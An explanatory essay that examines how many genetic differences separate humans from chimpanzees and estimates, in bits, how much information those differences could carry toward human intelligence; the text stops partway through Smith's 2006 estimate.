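# The Genetic Difference Between Humans and Chimpanzees as a Bound on the Information Behind Human Intelligence

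## The argument from a small genetic difference, and the terms it uses

Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans. Their lineage and ours separated roughly six million years ago, a short time in evolution, and human and chimpanzee DNA still match at the great majority of positions. Human and chimpanzee minds are much less similar. Apes can learn pieces of human language, such as manual signs, but Preuss (2013) notes in *Human Brain Evolution* that they do not organise them into anything with the form of human language. The human brain also has about three times the volume of a great ape's.

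Several writers have inferred from this contrast that human intelligence needs little genetic specification beyond what already builds an ape's brain. In *Behold the Talking Chimp*, an early statement of the puzzle, the psychologist Gary Marcus traced language, and whatever else sets humans apart, to changes in no more than about 1.5% of the letters in the genome. In 2013 he wrote in Nautilus' *The Mystery of Human Uniqueness* that a human brain is "a primate brain, tweaked."

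Step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. Human minds far exceed chimpanzee minds.
2. The two lineages split about six million years ago, so the genetic changes behind the difference all happened since then.
3. Few genetic changes separate the two species.
4. Only some of those changes concern the brain.
5. So the step from an ape's brain to human intelligence took little added genetic information.

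Hardly anyone disputes the first premise in this rough form, though Preuss found no consensus among specialists on what the human specialisations are, apart from language. Dates for the split vary (Preuss gives six to eight million years ago, Nautilus four to seven), which affects how much natural selection could have done since. The third and fourth premises need the most examination. "Few" could refer to letters, genes or proteins, and whether the differences are few depends on the unit. The conclusion then switches to "information", a different quantity with its own definition.

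### Letters, genes and switches

DNA is a long double strand. Each position along it, called a base pair, holds one of four chemical letters, A, C, G or T, and the human genome has roughly three billion positions. Cells copy their DNA before they divide and occasionally make mistakes. A mistake that swaps one letter for another can become a substitution, a single-letter difference between two species at a position both have. A mistake that adds or drops a stretch of DNA can become an indel.

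A gene here means a stretch of DNA that cells use to make a protein. Three DNA letters, called a triplet, specify each amino acid in the protein's chain. Different triplets can specify the same amino acid, so some substitutions inside a gene leave the protein unchanged.

Most of the genome is non-coding, meaning that cells make no protein from it, but some non-coding DNA has important functions. An enhancer, for example, is a piece of non-coding DNA that raises the activity of a gene in particular cells at particular times. Scientific American's *Regulating Evolution* calls such pieces genetic "switches". About two-thirds of the sequence that natural selection has protected from change is non-coding, according to *Evolution at Two Levels* (Carroll, 2005).

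The stickleback, a small fish, shows how a changed switch can alter the body. A protein called Pitx1 helps build several parts of the fish, including the pelvic fins. Some populations have lost most of the pelvis, yet their Pitx1 protein is the same as in fish with a full one. The gene is inactive in the tissue that would have made the fins but active elsewhere. Carroll concludes that mutations disabled one switch and left the others alone. A fault in the protein would have damaged every tissue that uses it, and selection would probably have removed it.

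The number of altered DNA letters is a poor guide to the size of the effect. A small edit to a genetic switch can remove a fin, and no one can tell by reading non-coding DNA which edits have such large effects and which do nothing. Marcus argues in Nautilus that because the genetic tinkering must have been modest, language is a "comparatively tiny cognitive enhancement" on what apes already had, but that conclusion does not follow.

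### Chance, selection and the third species

Every mutation starts in one individual. In neutral change, the mutation doesn't affect survival or reproduction, so its frequency rises and falls by chance, and occasionally it spreads to the whole species. In positive selection, the mutation spreads because its carriers leave more offspring. Both kinds of change appear as a differing letter when two genomes are compared, so a raw count of differences includes both.

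It also combines changes from two lineages. When a human letter differs from a chimpanzee letter, the change may have occurred in either lineage after the split, and only changes in the human lineage can help explain how humans came to differ from the common ancestor. Biologists distinguish the two by looking at a third species whose lineage branched off earlier, such as the gorilla. If the gorilla and chimpanzee match and the human differs, the ancestor most likely had the version the two apes share, and the change occurred in the human lineage. If the gorilla and human match, the change occurred in the chimpanzee lineage.

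Preuss discusses *FOXP2*, a gene in which a mutation causes an inherited speech disorder. Chimpanzees, gorillas and macaques all have the same FOXP2 protein. The human version differs at two of its 715 amino acids, so both changes occurred in the human lineage. Comparing humans with only one other species can mislead, because the same position may have changed more than once, and each additional species makes the conclusion more reliable.

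The *FOXP2* gene and its surroundings span some 267,000 base pairs, and Carroll estimates that humans and chimpanzees differ at more than 2,000 of them. He sees no particular reason to assume that the two amino acid differences that have attracted so much attention are the ones that matter.

### King and Wilson, 1975

The idea that a few genetic changes might have had large effects is older than genome sequencing. Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson, then at Berkeley, proposed it in *Evolution at two levels in humans and chimpanzees* (1975). Biologists expected the molecules of two such different animals to differ considerably, and King later told Science (2007) that a 1% difference was "heretical" at the time.

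They used four methods. Memorial University's course notes, *Bio4241 King + Wilson 1975* (2012), describe these and show the arithmetic. The most direct method was to compare the published sequences of 13 proteins. Of 2,633 amino acids, 19 differed, or 7.2 in every thousand. Tests of how antibodies react to the two species' proteins gave a similar result.

For 44 proteins, King and Wilson used electrophoresis, which drags proteins through a gel with an electric field so that some variants travel at different speeds. For an average gene, the human and chimpanzee versions had a 52% chance of looking identical. This figure can be converted to differences per thousand amino acids. The gel reveals about 27% of amino acid changes. If changes fall at random, with an average of *m* per protein, the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.27*m*), and setting this to 0.52 gives *m* of about 2.4. The proteins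 averaged 293 amino acids, so this comes to 8.2 differences per thousand, close to the direct count.

The remaining method compared the DNA itself. Researchers paired human strands with chimpanzee strands, heated the hybrid DNA, and measured how much lower the temperature was at which it separated than for purely human DNA. Each degree of difference corresponds to about one mismatch per hundred letters, and the researchers found that about 1.1% of the letters differed.

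The size of the difference also depends heavily on the unit counted. With an average of two or more changes per protein, close to nine proteins in ten should differ somewhere, even though more than 99% of the amino acids match. *Eighty percent of proteins are different between humans and chimpanzees* reports a similar figure to correct the common belief that the two species are extremely close. The correction is fair, but it does not contradict King and Wilson's measurements, since both figures describe the same sort of data.

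King and Wilson were struck that some animal groups contain species that look identical yet differ more than this. They reasoned that differences in the proteins could not account for the differences in anatomy and behaviour. They proposed instead, in words Preuss quotes, a "relatively small number of genetic changes in systems controlling the expression of genes". Expression means how active a gene is, and where and when it is active. They had in mind mutations in regulatory DNA and also large rearrangements, which can move a gene away from the regulatory DNA that controls it. Rearrangements were already visible under the microscope. Humans have 46 chromosomes and chimpanzees 48, and Memorial University counts at least ten large inversions or relocations and one fusion between them.

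This proposal contains two ideas, which have fared differently. The first is that changes in gene regulation matter most. Carroll points out that in 1975 this idea rested "entirely on negative data", because King and Wilson had shown that protein differences seemed insufficient to explain the differences between the species, but nobody had yet shown a regulatory change altering an animal's form. Thirty years later he could cite the stickleback and several other cases, and he judged that regulatory change should be the default hypothesis for the evolution of anatomy, including neural circuits.

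King and Wilson's other idea, the one that would support premise 3, is that the changes were few. The evidence for it is much weaker. Carroll expects traits such as brain size and the speech areas of the cortex to be highly polygenic, meaning that many genetic variants of small effect shape them. Preuss says that the writings of the 1970s led biologists to expect a handful of key changes, and that the differences found since then are far more extensive than anyone had supposed.

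### Bits, and the cost of turning one text into another

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two such questions are enough to identify one of the four DNA letters (first whether it is one of A and C, then which of the remaining two it is). A base pair therefore holds at most two bits, and a sequence of 17 letters holds at most 34.

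It can take far fewer if the recipient already has a similar text. Chern, Ochoa and colleagues, in *Reference Based Genome Compression*, give an example that shortens to this:

- Text in hand: AATGTAGGTACATAAG
- Text wanted: AATGCAGGTACTATAAG

Changing the fifth letter to C and then inserting a T after the eleventh turns one into the other. Each instruction has to give the kind of edit (one bit if there are only two kinds), a place among 16 (four bits) and a letter (two bits). That makes seven bits per edit and 14 in all, plus a little more to give the number of edits. Most of these bits specify the place. Specifying a place takes more bits in a longer text, so describing a single changed letter in a whole genome takes many more bits than the two for the letter itself.

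Conditional description length is the number of bits needed to specify one thing to someone who already has another. Its exact version is conditional Kolmogorov complexity, K(x|y), which *The Similarity Metric* defines as the length of the shortest program that computes x when given y as input. In the argument about intelligence, x would be the human genome and y the genome of the common ancestor, for which the chimpanzee genome is an imperfect stand-in.

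No procedure can compute the shortest length in general, so every figure obtained in practice is an upper bound, and a better method may lower it. For example, Chern and colleagues stored James Watson's genome in 6.99 megabytes, using another human genome as a reference. Stanford Engineering's *Making personalized medicine practical* reports a later method that stored the same genome in 2.5 megabytes.

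The measure also depends on direction. K(human|chimpanzee) and K(chimpanzee|human) can differ because a short instruction is enough to delete a long passage, but restoring the passage requires spelling it out.

The difference is an absolute number. Li and colleagues observe that a difference of 1,000 bits seems small between two strings of a million bits but very large between two strings of 1,000 bits. A writer who calls the human addition "little" may mean that it is little compared with the genome or little compared with something an engineer might write down, and the first can be true even if the second is false.

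### Three claims in one

The argument's conclusion is that the added information is small. People often confuse this with the stronger claims that human intelligence as a whole is simple and that general intelligence is easy to find or build.

Take simplicity first. One way to specify a human genome is to specify an ape's genome and then list the edits, so, up to a small constant,

K(human) ≤ K(ape) + K(human|ape).

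The argument concerns only the last term, not K(ape), which covers everything evolution had accumulated by the time of the split, including a large, working primate brain. Similarly, Watson's genome fits in 7 megabytes for someone who already has a human genome, but the general-purpose compressor gzip needed 834.8 megabytes without one, so the small first figure doesn't show that a human being is simple. To conclude that the whole is simple because the addition is small, one needs a separate reason to think that the ape's share is simple too, or that most of it has nothing to do with intelligence.

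Ease of discovery is a further step, because a short description can be very hard to find. A random password of 80 bits is short, but a machine making a billion guesses a second would need about 38 million years to try every possibility. Description length excludes this effort by design; the definition that Li and colleagues use ignores computing time altogether. Evolution could work through intermediate forms that were each good enough to survive, rather than guess blindly, and it had very many animals to try them on. A count of edits in the finished genome cannot show how much that helped, or whether an engineer has anything comparable. An engineer who starts without an ape's brain also has to supply whatever in K(ape) turns out to matter.

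## Comparing the genomes: how many differences there are

King and Wilson had only an average, which doesn't identify the individual edits that turn an ape's genome into a human one. The first nearly complete catalogue of the differences appeared thirty years later, when *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium, 2005) compared the human genome with that of Clint, a captive-born male chimpanzee of West African ancestry.

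### The 2005 draft

Sequencing machines of the time read DNA in short fragments, and software joined the fragments whose ends overlapped. Clint's draft covered about 94% of the chimpanzee genome, though in hundreds of thousands of pieces. Half of the sequence lay in unbroken stretches of more than 15,700 letters. The Consortium matched these pieces to the human genome and kept the pairs in which each stretch was the other's best match, about 2.4 billion letters in all.

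The letters differed at 1.23% of the matched positions, or about 35 million substitutions across the genome. Some of these do not separate the species, because people also differ from one another, and so do chimpanzees. The Consortium estimated that this variation within the two species accounts for 14–22% of the differences, so at most 1.06% of positions differ between humans in general and chimpanzees in general.

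Indels are far fewer, about 5 million, but they affect more DNA. Most are tiny, with 45% involving a single letter and 96% fewer than 20. The roughly 70,000 longer than 80 letters contain 73% of the affected DNA. About a quarter of these longer ones are new copies of transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to other places in the genome, and more than a third consist of short sequences repeated end to end. With the very longest indels included, each genome has 40–45 million letters that the other lacks, for a total of about 90 million, or 3%.

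The Consortium had the most trouble with duplications, because software that works from short fragments has difficulty telling nearly identical copies apart. Duplications affect more DNA than substitutions do. Scientific American's *Relative Distance* reported that duplications and rearrangements of longer stretches add 2.7% to the 1.2% difference from single-letter changes.

### The complete genomes of 2025

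Repeated sequences were the main obstacle to completing the genomes. If a repeated sequence is longer than the fragments a machine can read, many fragments look alike and nobody can tell where each belongs. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, largely overcame this problem for six species: the chimpanzee, the bonobo, the gorilla, two species of orangutan, and the siamang, a kind of gibbon.

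They combined two kinds of sequencing, one that gives very accurate reads and another that gives less accurate reads that can exceed 100,000 letters, long enough to cross most repeats. Software assembled the accurate reads first, then used the long ones to extend the assembly through the repeated passages. An ape, like a person, inherits one set of chromosomes from each parent, and the team kept the two sets apart. They did this with the parents' DNA for the bonobo and the gorilla, and with data on which pieces of DNA lie close together in the cell for the others. They assembled 215 of the 290 chromosomes from end to end without a gap. Half of the new chimpanzee sequence lies in unbroken stretches of 146 million letters or more, about nine thousand times the corresponding length in Clint's draft.

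Yoo and colleagues used the segments that align reliably to date the human–chimpanzee split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. Across all their comparisons, between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome had no simple one-to-one alignment with another genome. These gaps affected 5 to 15 times as many letters as substitutions did.

Those ranges cover several species. The values for chimpanzees are in the supplement to *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, which also defines the two quantities. Each comparison takes one genome as the target. Substitution divergence is the share of the target's positions where the other genome has a different letter. Gap divergence is the share of the target's positions that do not align to the other genome at all. The science communicator Gutsick Gibbon, in *No, a New Paper Did NOT Discover Humans and Chimps are "Only 85% Similar"*, read the human–chimpanzee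 averages off the supplement's charts: 1.5–1.6% for substitutions and, for gaps, 12.5% or 13.3% depending on the comparison. The gaps therefore affect about eight times as many letters. (The supplement's prose gives the substitution figure as 0.15–0.16%, but this must be a misplaced decimal point. It would make a chimpanzee as close to a human as another human is, and the supplement's alignment tables imply about 1.3%.)

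The substitution figure has risen only from 1.23% to between 1.3% and 1.6%, even though the new genomes include regions that the draft left out. The total number of substitutions depends on the length of DNA used in the calculation. Sandwalk (2025), a blog on molecular evolution, calculates about 44 million substitutions by taking 1.4% of a 3.1-billion-letter genome.

### Why 1%, 4% and 15% can all be correct

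The three percentages in circulation count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% | Letters that differ | Positions that align |
| About 4% | Letters that differ, plus letters in indels | The sequence the 2005 draft could compare |
| About 15% | Letters that differ, plus every letter without a one-to-one match | The whole target genome |

*Human and Chimpanzee* (The Panda's Thumb, 2025) compares two sequences of 60 letters that differ by one substitution and one insertion of nine letters. Divided by 60, the difference is 3.3% if we count the two mutations and 16.7% if we count the ten affected letters. Biologists count mutations to measure how much evolution has taken place, since an insertion of 1,000 letters is normally one event. Counting letters measures how much text has no counterpart. Neither count quite measures the length of a list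 of edits, because an instruction to copy an existing passage can be short however long the passage is, while new text has to be spelled out.

Two different sums happen to give a difference of about 4%. The review *Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes* adds the 90 million letters of indels to the 35 million substitutions. Scientific American adds the 2.7% from duplications and rearrangements to the 1.2% from substitutions.

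Even the lowest figure depends on the method. In *MUMmer4* (2018), Marçais and colleagues tested their alignment program on the two genomes and found a 1.93% difference across 2.78 billion matched letters. They matched 16% more sequence than the Consortium had and suspected that the Consortium had also counted fewer of the small indels.

### What the gaps contain

Thirteen per cent of the genome is about 400 million letters. There are good reasons to think that most of this sequence has a source in the ape genome. If all of it were new, the human addition would be much larger than the 1% figure suggests.

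Much of the differing sequence is repetitive. Yoo and colleagues catalogued the regions that differ in structure and found an average of 327 million letters per ape lineage, about 10% of the genome. These regions include centromeres, where the cell's machinery attaches to a chromosome during division, the short arms of certain chromosomes, and large blocks near the chromosome ends of chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas that consist of a 32-letter unit repeated many times. In the chimpanzee these blocks add up to 270 million letters over both sets of chromosomes, more than 4% of the total. Humans don't have them, so the blocks increase the gap figure when the chimpanzee genome is the target but aren't counted when the human genome is. Some of the divergent regions are rich in genes, however, so it would be wrong to dismiss the whole 10% as unimportant.

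Gaps in an alignment can also come from missing data and technical problems, as well as from real gains and losses of DNA, according to the supplement to *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*. Comparing one human genome with another gives some idea of how much this matters. The table shows the share of the target genome, excluding the sex chromosomes, that each of the three alignment programs in the supplement could not match one to one.

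| Program | Against another human | Against a chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|
| wfmash | 3.4% | 12.5–13.3% |
| Minigraph-Cactus | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Progressive Cactus | 11.0% | 15.0% |

Depending on the program, the gap between two humans is from a quarter to almost three-quarters as large as the gap between a human and a chimpanzee. Subtracting the human-human gap from the human-chimpanzee gap leaves roughly four to ten percentage points. This subtraction is crude, because the same stretch of DNA can vary among people and also differ between the species, but it shows how much the result depends on the software.

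A missing one-to-one match also doesn't mean that the sequence is absent from the other genome. In an analysis quoted in the discussion below Gutsick Gibbon's post, Zachary Ardern searched the chimpanzee genome for the human sequences that fall in gaps. Most had a close match in the corresponding chimpanzee chromosome, and some had many. When a sequence has several good matches, an aligner may assign it to none of them.

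### The dispute over 15%

The gap figures caused a public controversy within weeks. Casey Luskin of the Discovery Institute, an American organisation that promotes intelligent design, added the 13.3% for gaps to the 1.6% for substitutions and said that the two genomes are "at least 14.9 percent different". He accused *Nature*, which had published the study, of burying the result in the supplement. The Panda's Thumb blog counted sixteen articles on the subject from the Institute between 20 May and 26 June 2025.

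Luskin reproduced the supplement's chart of gap divergence but left out the lower part, which shows the differences within each species. By the same measure, two gorilla genomes differ by 13.8%, slightly more than a human and a chimpanzee do, and two chimpanzee genomes differ by 8–9%. After critics noticed, he restored the lower part and said he had cut it for simplicity. He added that differences within species were irrelevant to his point, which was only that biologists had been wrong to put the difference between humans and chimpanzees at 1%.

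His supporters had one reasonable technical argument. Salvo's *The “1 Percent” Deception* pointed out that researchers had assembled most earlier ape genomes using the human genome as a template, which could make apes look more human than they are. Yoo and colleagues also acknowledge this bias. But the new genomes avoid it, and the substitution figure hardly changed.

Most of the replies were about what the number measures. Gutsick Gibbon asked three of the study's authors, who told her that it does not change the understanding of how humans and chimpanzees are related. She also argued that alignment figures of this size were not new, and *MUMmer4* supports this, since its 2.78 billion matched letters were only 90% of the human sequence. The Natural Historian's *Apples, Oranges, and Genomes* (2026) compared human genomes in the same way and concluded that two people might be only 90–94% similar.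 One Han Chinese man's genome, for instance, contains some 330 million letters that have no counterpart in the standard complete human genome.

Luskin's answer, published in Mind Matters (2025), was that his critics accept the 15% and are merely looking for ways to call it unimportant. At least one prominent biologist, Jerry Coyne, did accept it. In *Human and chimp genome comparison* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025), he called the familiar 98% similarity wrong and put the difference at about 15%. He later added that the two figures come from different methods, and that both methods give the same family tree of the great apes.

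That last claim gives the gap figure too much weight. Darwinian Conservatism (2025) lists the supplement's gap values for comparisons with humans: 13.3% for the chimpanzee, 14.4% for the bonobo, 16.5% for the Sumatran orangutan and 27.3% for the gorilla. By this measure, the orangutan would be more closely related to us than the gorilla is, although its lineage branched off some eight million years earlier. Substitutions put the apes in the right order, at about 1.5% for the chimpanzee, 2% for the gorilla and 3.6% for the orangutan. Luskin was right that "1%" does not describe the whole genome, but gap divergence is a poor measure of kinship and of how much new genetic sequence humans have.

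### Counting genes

The proteins of the two species are about 99% identical, as King and Wilson had found from a much smaller sample. The Consortium compared 13,454 genes that each have one clear counterpart in the other species. It found that 29% of them encode identical proteins, and that a typical protein differs by two amino acids, one changed in each lineage.

This comparison leaves out genes that only one of the species has and genes whose number of copies differs between them. Yoo and colleagues found between 22,114 and 23,735 protein-coding genes in each ape, with slightly more than 1,000 that appear to be gained, duplicated or lost relative to humans. Very few of these differences involve a gene with no relative. The team searched 19,244 primate genes for ones largely restricted to humans and found six candidates, one of which is also present in gorillas.

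Duplication is the more common mechanism. Yoo and colleagues attribute 41.9 million letters of duplicated DNA to the human lineage alone, more than the Consortium's count of substitutions in both lineages combined. But in most ape species, about a third of the duplications differ between an individual's two sets of chromosomes, so those duplications are not fixed in the species.

The number of working genes that resulted is much smaller. About 100 genes have extra copies in humans only. Megan Dennis and colleagues, in *The evolution and population diversity of human-specific segmental duplications* (2017), reconstructed the history of 80 such genes from 33 gene families. In ten of the families, everyone has the additional copy, cells produce a processed transcript from it, and no common mutation disables it. These ten include the families of *SRGAP2C* and *ARHGAP11B*, which biologists have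 since tested in developing brains. Yoo and colleagues now estimate that cells transcribe hundreds of duplications in each ape lineage, but a transcript alone does not show that a gene makes a useful protein.

### Two people, and the limits of counting

The supplement to *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* gives the substitution divergence between two human genomes as 0.16%, or about 4.6 million of the 2.9 billion letters outside the sex chromosomes. One of its alignment tables implies a lower number, about 3.2 million, because it counts only the DNA that this program could align. A single set of chromosomes from one person therefore differs from a single set from another at three to five million letters, about a tenth as many as separate a human from a chimpanzee. Gaps between the two people affect about another 100 million letters, on the lowest of the three estimates.

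Two people's genomes can differ by millions of letters, yet both people have human minds and can learn a language. How differently two individuals will think therefore cannot be predicted from the number of differences between their genomes.

The number mostly reflects how fast mutations arise and how long they have been accumulating. For example, a C followed by a G mutates 10 to 12 times as often as other letters, for chemical reasons. The Consortium found that these positions make up 2.1% of the aligned DNA but account for a quarter of the substitutions. The Y chromosome differs between the species by 1.9% and the X by 0.94%, but this doesn't mean the Y contributed twice as much to making us human. The Y probably differs more because more mutations arise in males, and the Y passes only from father to son.

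The same limit applies to the larger counts. Yoo and colleagues argue that the many duplications and rearrangements challenge the view, dating back to King and Wilson, that subtle changes in regulatory DNA contributed most to the differences between ape species. The duplications show that there was more raw material than biologists had realised. But whether they contributed more than the regulatory changes depends on their effects, which a count of letters doesn't measure.

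The Broad Institute, which co-led the work, estimated in the press release for the 2005 draft that as many as 3 million of the roughly 40 million substitutions and indels fall in genes or other functional DNA. This is an upper limit on the number of changes that have any effect, because in the Consortium's data a typical gene has two substitutions that change an amino acid and three that leave the protein unchanged.

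## Converting the differences into bits

The counts above are enough to calculate the length of a list of edits in bits. Substitutions are the easiest to start with, because each one needs only a position and a new letter.

### Substitutions in both lineages

These calculations use the 2005 rate of 1.23% and the 2.85 billion positions that *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* scores in the human genome. The crudest way to record where the genomes differ is to mark every position "same" or "different", at one bit each. That takes 356 megabytes (a megabyte is a million bytes, and a byte is eight bits).

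It is also wasteful, since the answer is "same" almost 99 times in 100. A shorter list gives the distance from each difference to the next. The average distance is 81 letters, and with a good code a distance takes 7.8 bits on average. Information theory has a formula for the cost per position when a share *p* of the positions differ:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For *p* = 0.0123 this is 0.078 + 0.018, or about 0.096 bits per position. Over 2.85 billion positions it adds up to 273 million bits, or 34 megabytes.

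The new letters take much less space. If the three possible replacements for a letter were equally likely, specifying the right one would take log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. But swaps between A and G and between C and T are about twice as common as all other swaps combined, which lowers the average to 1.25 bits. For 35 million substitutions, this adds 5.5 megabytes, bringing the whole list to about 40 megabytes, or nine bits per substitution.

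This is an upper bound for the substitutions. The number of ways to choose *k* places out of *n* is never more than 2 to the power *n*H(*k*/*n*), so the list is long enough for any arrangement of the differences. Any pattern can only shorten it. For example, a code that uses the high mutation rate of a C followed by a G needs 31 megabytes for the places instead of 34.

The total depends more on the choice of difference rate than on the choice of code. Removing variation within each species leaves a rate of at most 1.06%, which gives a total of 35 megabytes. The 1.93% rate in *MUMmer4*, which probably includes more small indels, gives 58 megabytes.

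### The human lineage alone

We can leave out the changes in the chimpanzee's lineage by assuming they are exactly half of the total. The human lineage then has 17.5 million substitutions, at 0.615% of positions. Recording where they are takes 0.054 bits per position, or 19 megabytes, and recording the new letters takes just under 3 megabytes, for a total of 22 megabytes.

That is a little more than half of 40, because the remaining changes are farther apart and specifying each position takes about one more bit, bringing each substitution to ten bits. The edits now apply to the common ancestor's genome, not the chimpanzee's.

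Many of the 17.5 million are not shared by all humans, or are hard to assign to one lineage. *The gene-regulatory evolution of the human skeleton* (Yan, Mishol and colleagues, 2026) used a much stricter count. It included a position only if the chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans in a set of 139 animals all had one letter and more than 15,000 people all had another. Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct kinds of human, also had to have the human letter. The count also excluded repetitive DNA and positions with poor data. This left 5,731,772 substitutions, which would take about 8 megabytes to list.

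### Changes in functional DNA

Most of these changes probably had no effect. To estimate how many could have mattered, biologists look for DNA that natural selection preserves, where new mutations tend to harm their carriers and disappear. The share of the genome made up of such DNA is roughly the share of new mutations that will hit something functional.

Estimates of the protected share of the human genome depend on the method. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* finds protected stretches that cover 5.1% of the genome. In *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, Ponting (2023) reports that a comparison of 240 mammals gave an estimate of at least 11.6%, a third higher than an earlier estimate.

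Comparisons between species can miss DNA that became functional only recently. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by looking at variation among living people. Harmful variants stay rare, so an excess of rare variants in a class of DNA suggests that selection is acting there. Using nearby inactive DNA as a baseline, the paper estimates that mutations would be harmful, mostly very slightly, in 7–9% of the non-coding genome. Including protein-coding DNA would change the figure by about one percentage point, because it makes up so little of the genome.

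This share seems the best one to use because the question is about humans. Applying it to 22 megabytes leaves 1.5 to 2 megabytes. The lower share gives 1.1 megabytes, and the higher share gives 2.6 megabytes.

Functional DNA, however, holds a smaller share of the differences than its share of the genome, because selection removes changes from it. *A Scan for Positively Selected Genes* reports that humans and chimpanzees differ at 103,606 of 17.7 million coding letters, or 0.59%, which is less than half the genome-wide rate. If all functional DNA had changed as slowly as these coding letters, the list would shrink to about 0.9 megabytes.

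Another correction raises the estimate. The calculation so far gives each difference's position within the functional DNA only, which assumes that the reader of the list already knows which DNA is functional. Without that assumption, each position takes nearly four more bits, and a list of 1.7 megabytes grows to 2.3 megabytes.

Yan and colleagues' catalogue of 5.7 million substitutions allows a more direct estimate. Of these, 472,528 lie in DNA whose chemical marks suggest that it regulates genes. Given a map of that DNA, listing them takes about 0.7 megabytes. This DNA covers 7.62% of the genome and contains 8.2% of the substitutions, so substitutions are no rarer there than elsewhere, probably because most letters in a regulatory region are free to vary. Di and colleagues estimate that 91% of new mutations in active enhancers are neutral.

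A looser definition of "functional" makes the count several times larger. *Complex genetic architecture underlies human hand and foot evolution* counts 2,461,335 human substitutions in DNA that is open to regulatory proteins in the developing skeleton of the hand and foot. At ten bits each, the substitutions for this one part of the body would take 3 megabytes. The same count for the chimpanzee lineage is 2,012,269, which is nearly as many, and nobody would use that number to measure how much intelligence chimpanzees gained.

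### The human accelerated regions

A much shorter list results if we keep only the human accelerated regions, or HARs, the stretches of DNA that hardly changed across other animals but changed unusually fast in the human lineage. A combined catalogue has 3,171 of them. Suppose first that each is 250 letters long and has five human changes. Describing one then takes:

- 21.2 bits to say where it is. A free-standing address among 2.85 billion positions would take 31, but a list in order along the genome needs only the distance from one HAR to the next.
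- 32.9 bits to say which five of the 250 letters changed, since there are about 7.8 billion ways to choose five.
- 6.3 bits for the five new letters.

The total is about 60 bits per HAR, or 24 kilobytes for all of them (a kilobyte here is a thousand bytes).

The round numbers are close to the measured averages. Capra, Erwin and colleagues (2013), in *Many human accelerated regions are developmental enhancers*, measured an average length of 257 letters in 2,649 non-coding HARs. *The role of contactin-associated protein-like 2 in neurodevelopmental disease* gives an average of 266 letters, with 1.7 human changes per hundred letters compared with 0.2 in the chimpanzee versions. That is 4.5 human changes per HAR. Using 266 and 4.5 instead of 250 and 5 lowers the total to 23 kilobytes. However, the number of changes now varies between HARs, and recording it takes about three bits per HAR, which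 brings the total back to 24 kilobytes. The lengths also vary widely, and recording each one exactly would add at most 4 kilobytes.

So 24 kilobytes is a sound figure for the changes in HARs but a poor one for the changes that made us human, because many important changes would fail the statistical test for a HAR. The test starts from DNA that is strongly conserved in other species, but Di and colleagues found that the 5% of non-coding sites most conserved across primates account for only about 17% of harmful mutations. A HAR also needs several changes close together, while Franchini and Pollard (2017), in *Human evolution*, point to regions where one or two changes are associated with a different level of enhancer activity. They also note that most searches for HARs deliberately exclude duplications and other large rearrangements. Caglayan and Konopka (2023), in *Decoding DNA sequence-driven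 evolution of the human brain epigenome at cellular resolution*, found regulatory regions in the cerebral cortex that had diverged less sharply in humans than HARs have but were more numerous.

However, many HARs may have nothing to do with the brain. Capra and colleagues trained a program to recognise enhancers that are active in embryos. It picked out 773 of the 2,649 HARs and predicted that 251 of those are active in the developing brain. The changes in those 251 would fit in 2 kilobytes. This shows how far the total can fall when each filter removes most of what the last one left, but 2 kilobytes should not be taken as the amount of information behind human intelligence.

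### What a duplication costs

Everything so far concerns substitutions. For duplications, the number of letters is a very poor guide to the number of bits.

Suppose a stretch of 250,000 letters is copied to another place in the genome. Spelled out as new text, it would take 500,000 bits. An instruction to copy it needs only four items:

| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| Where the original starts, in a genome of 3.14 billion letters | 31.5 |
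| How long the stretch is | 18 |
| Where the copy goes | 31.5 |
| Whether the copy runs forwards or backwards | 1 |
| Total | 82 |

The genome size is Yoo and colleagues' figure for the chimpanzee. This duplication involves as many letters as 250,000 substitutions but takes only about as many bits to describe as eight substitutions.

The copy then collects mutations of its own, and describing these soon takes more bits than describing the duplication. If 0.5% of its letters have changed, listing the 1,250 substitutions takes about 13,000 bits, which is still a small fraction of the 500,000 bits needed to write out the copy in full.

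The same reasoning applies to the 41.9 million letters of duplicated DNA that Yoo and colleagues attribute to the human lineage. Stored as new text, they would take 10.5 megabytes. If they arose in pieces of 10,000 letters, the copying instructions would take 41 kilobytes, and later changes to 0.5% of the letters would add about 270 kilobytes. The true sizes and ages vary, but duplications would still add little to the 22 megabytes of substitutions.

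About 400 million letters of the human genome have no one-to-one match in the chimpanzee genome. Writing them all out at two bits each would take 100 megabytes, and the positions and lengths of the indels would take about 10 more, which gives a loose upper bound for all the gaps together. With the 40 megabytes for substitutions, an entire human genome could be described in roughly 150 megabytes to someone who has a chimpanzee's. The shortest description must be far shorter, because most of the sequence without a one-to-one match is very similar to sequence elsewhere in the chimpanzee genome and could be copied from there.

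### Smith's estimate of a blueprint for intelligence

In *Information content of human intelligence and life*, Smith (2006) estimated the information content of intelligence itself at either 6 or 81 kilobytes.

He pictured human development as a pipeline. Information starts in the DNA, passes into RNA and proteins, directs the growth of the body and brain, and ends up in speech and books. If everything has to pass through one narrow stage, what fits through that stage limits how much genetic information can reach the brain. Smith placed the bottleneck at what he called the proteome. The word usually means a cell's full set of proteins, but he used it for the whole network of reactions among proteins and other molecules. His calculation goes like this:

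1. Count the kinds of molecule. With 23,000 proteins and a guess of 10,000 other important chemicals, there are 33,000.
2. Assume that two others directly affect the level of each. Naming the pair takes about 29 bits.
3. Allow 48 bits per molecule for the strengths of its interactions and 5 for its starting concentration.
4. Add these up to get 2.4 million bits for a human being.
5. Keep 2% of the total as the part that makes humans intelligent. This leaves 48,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes.

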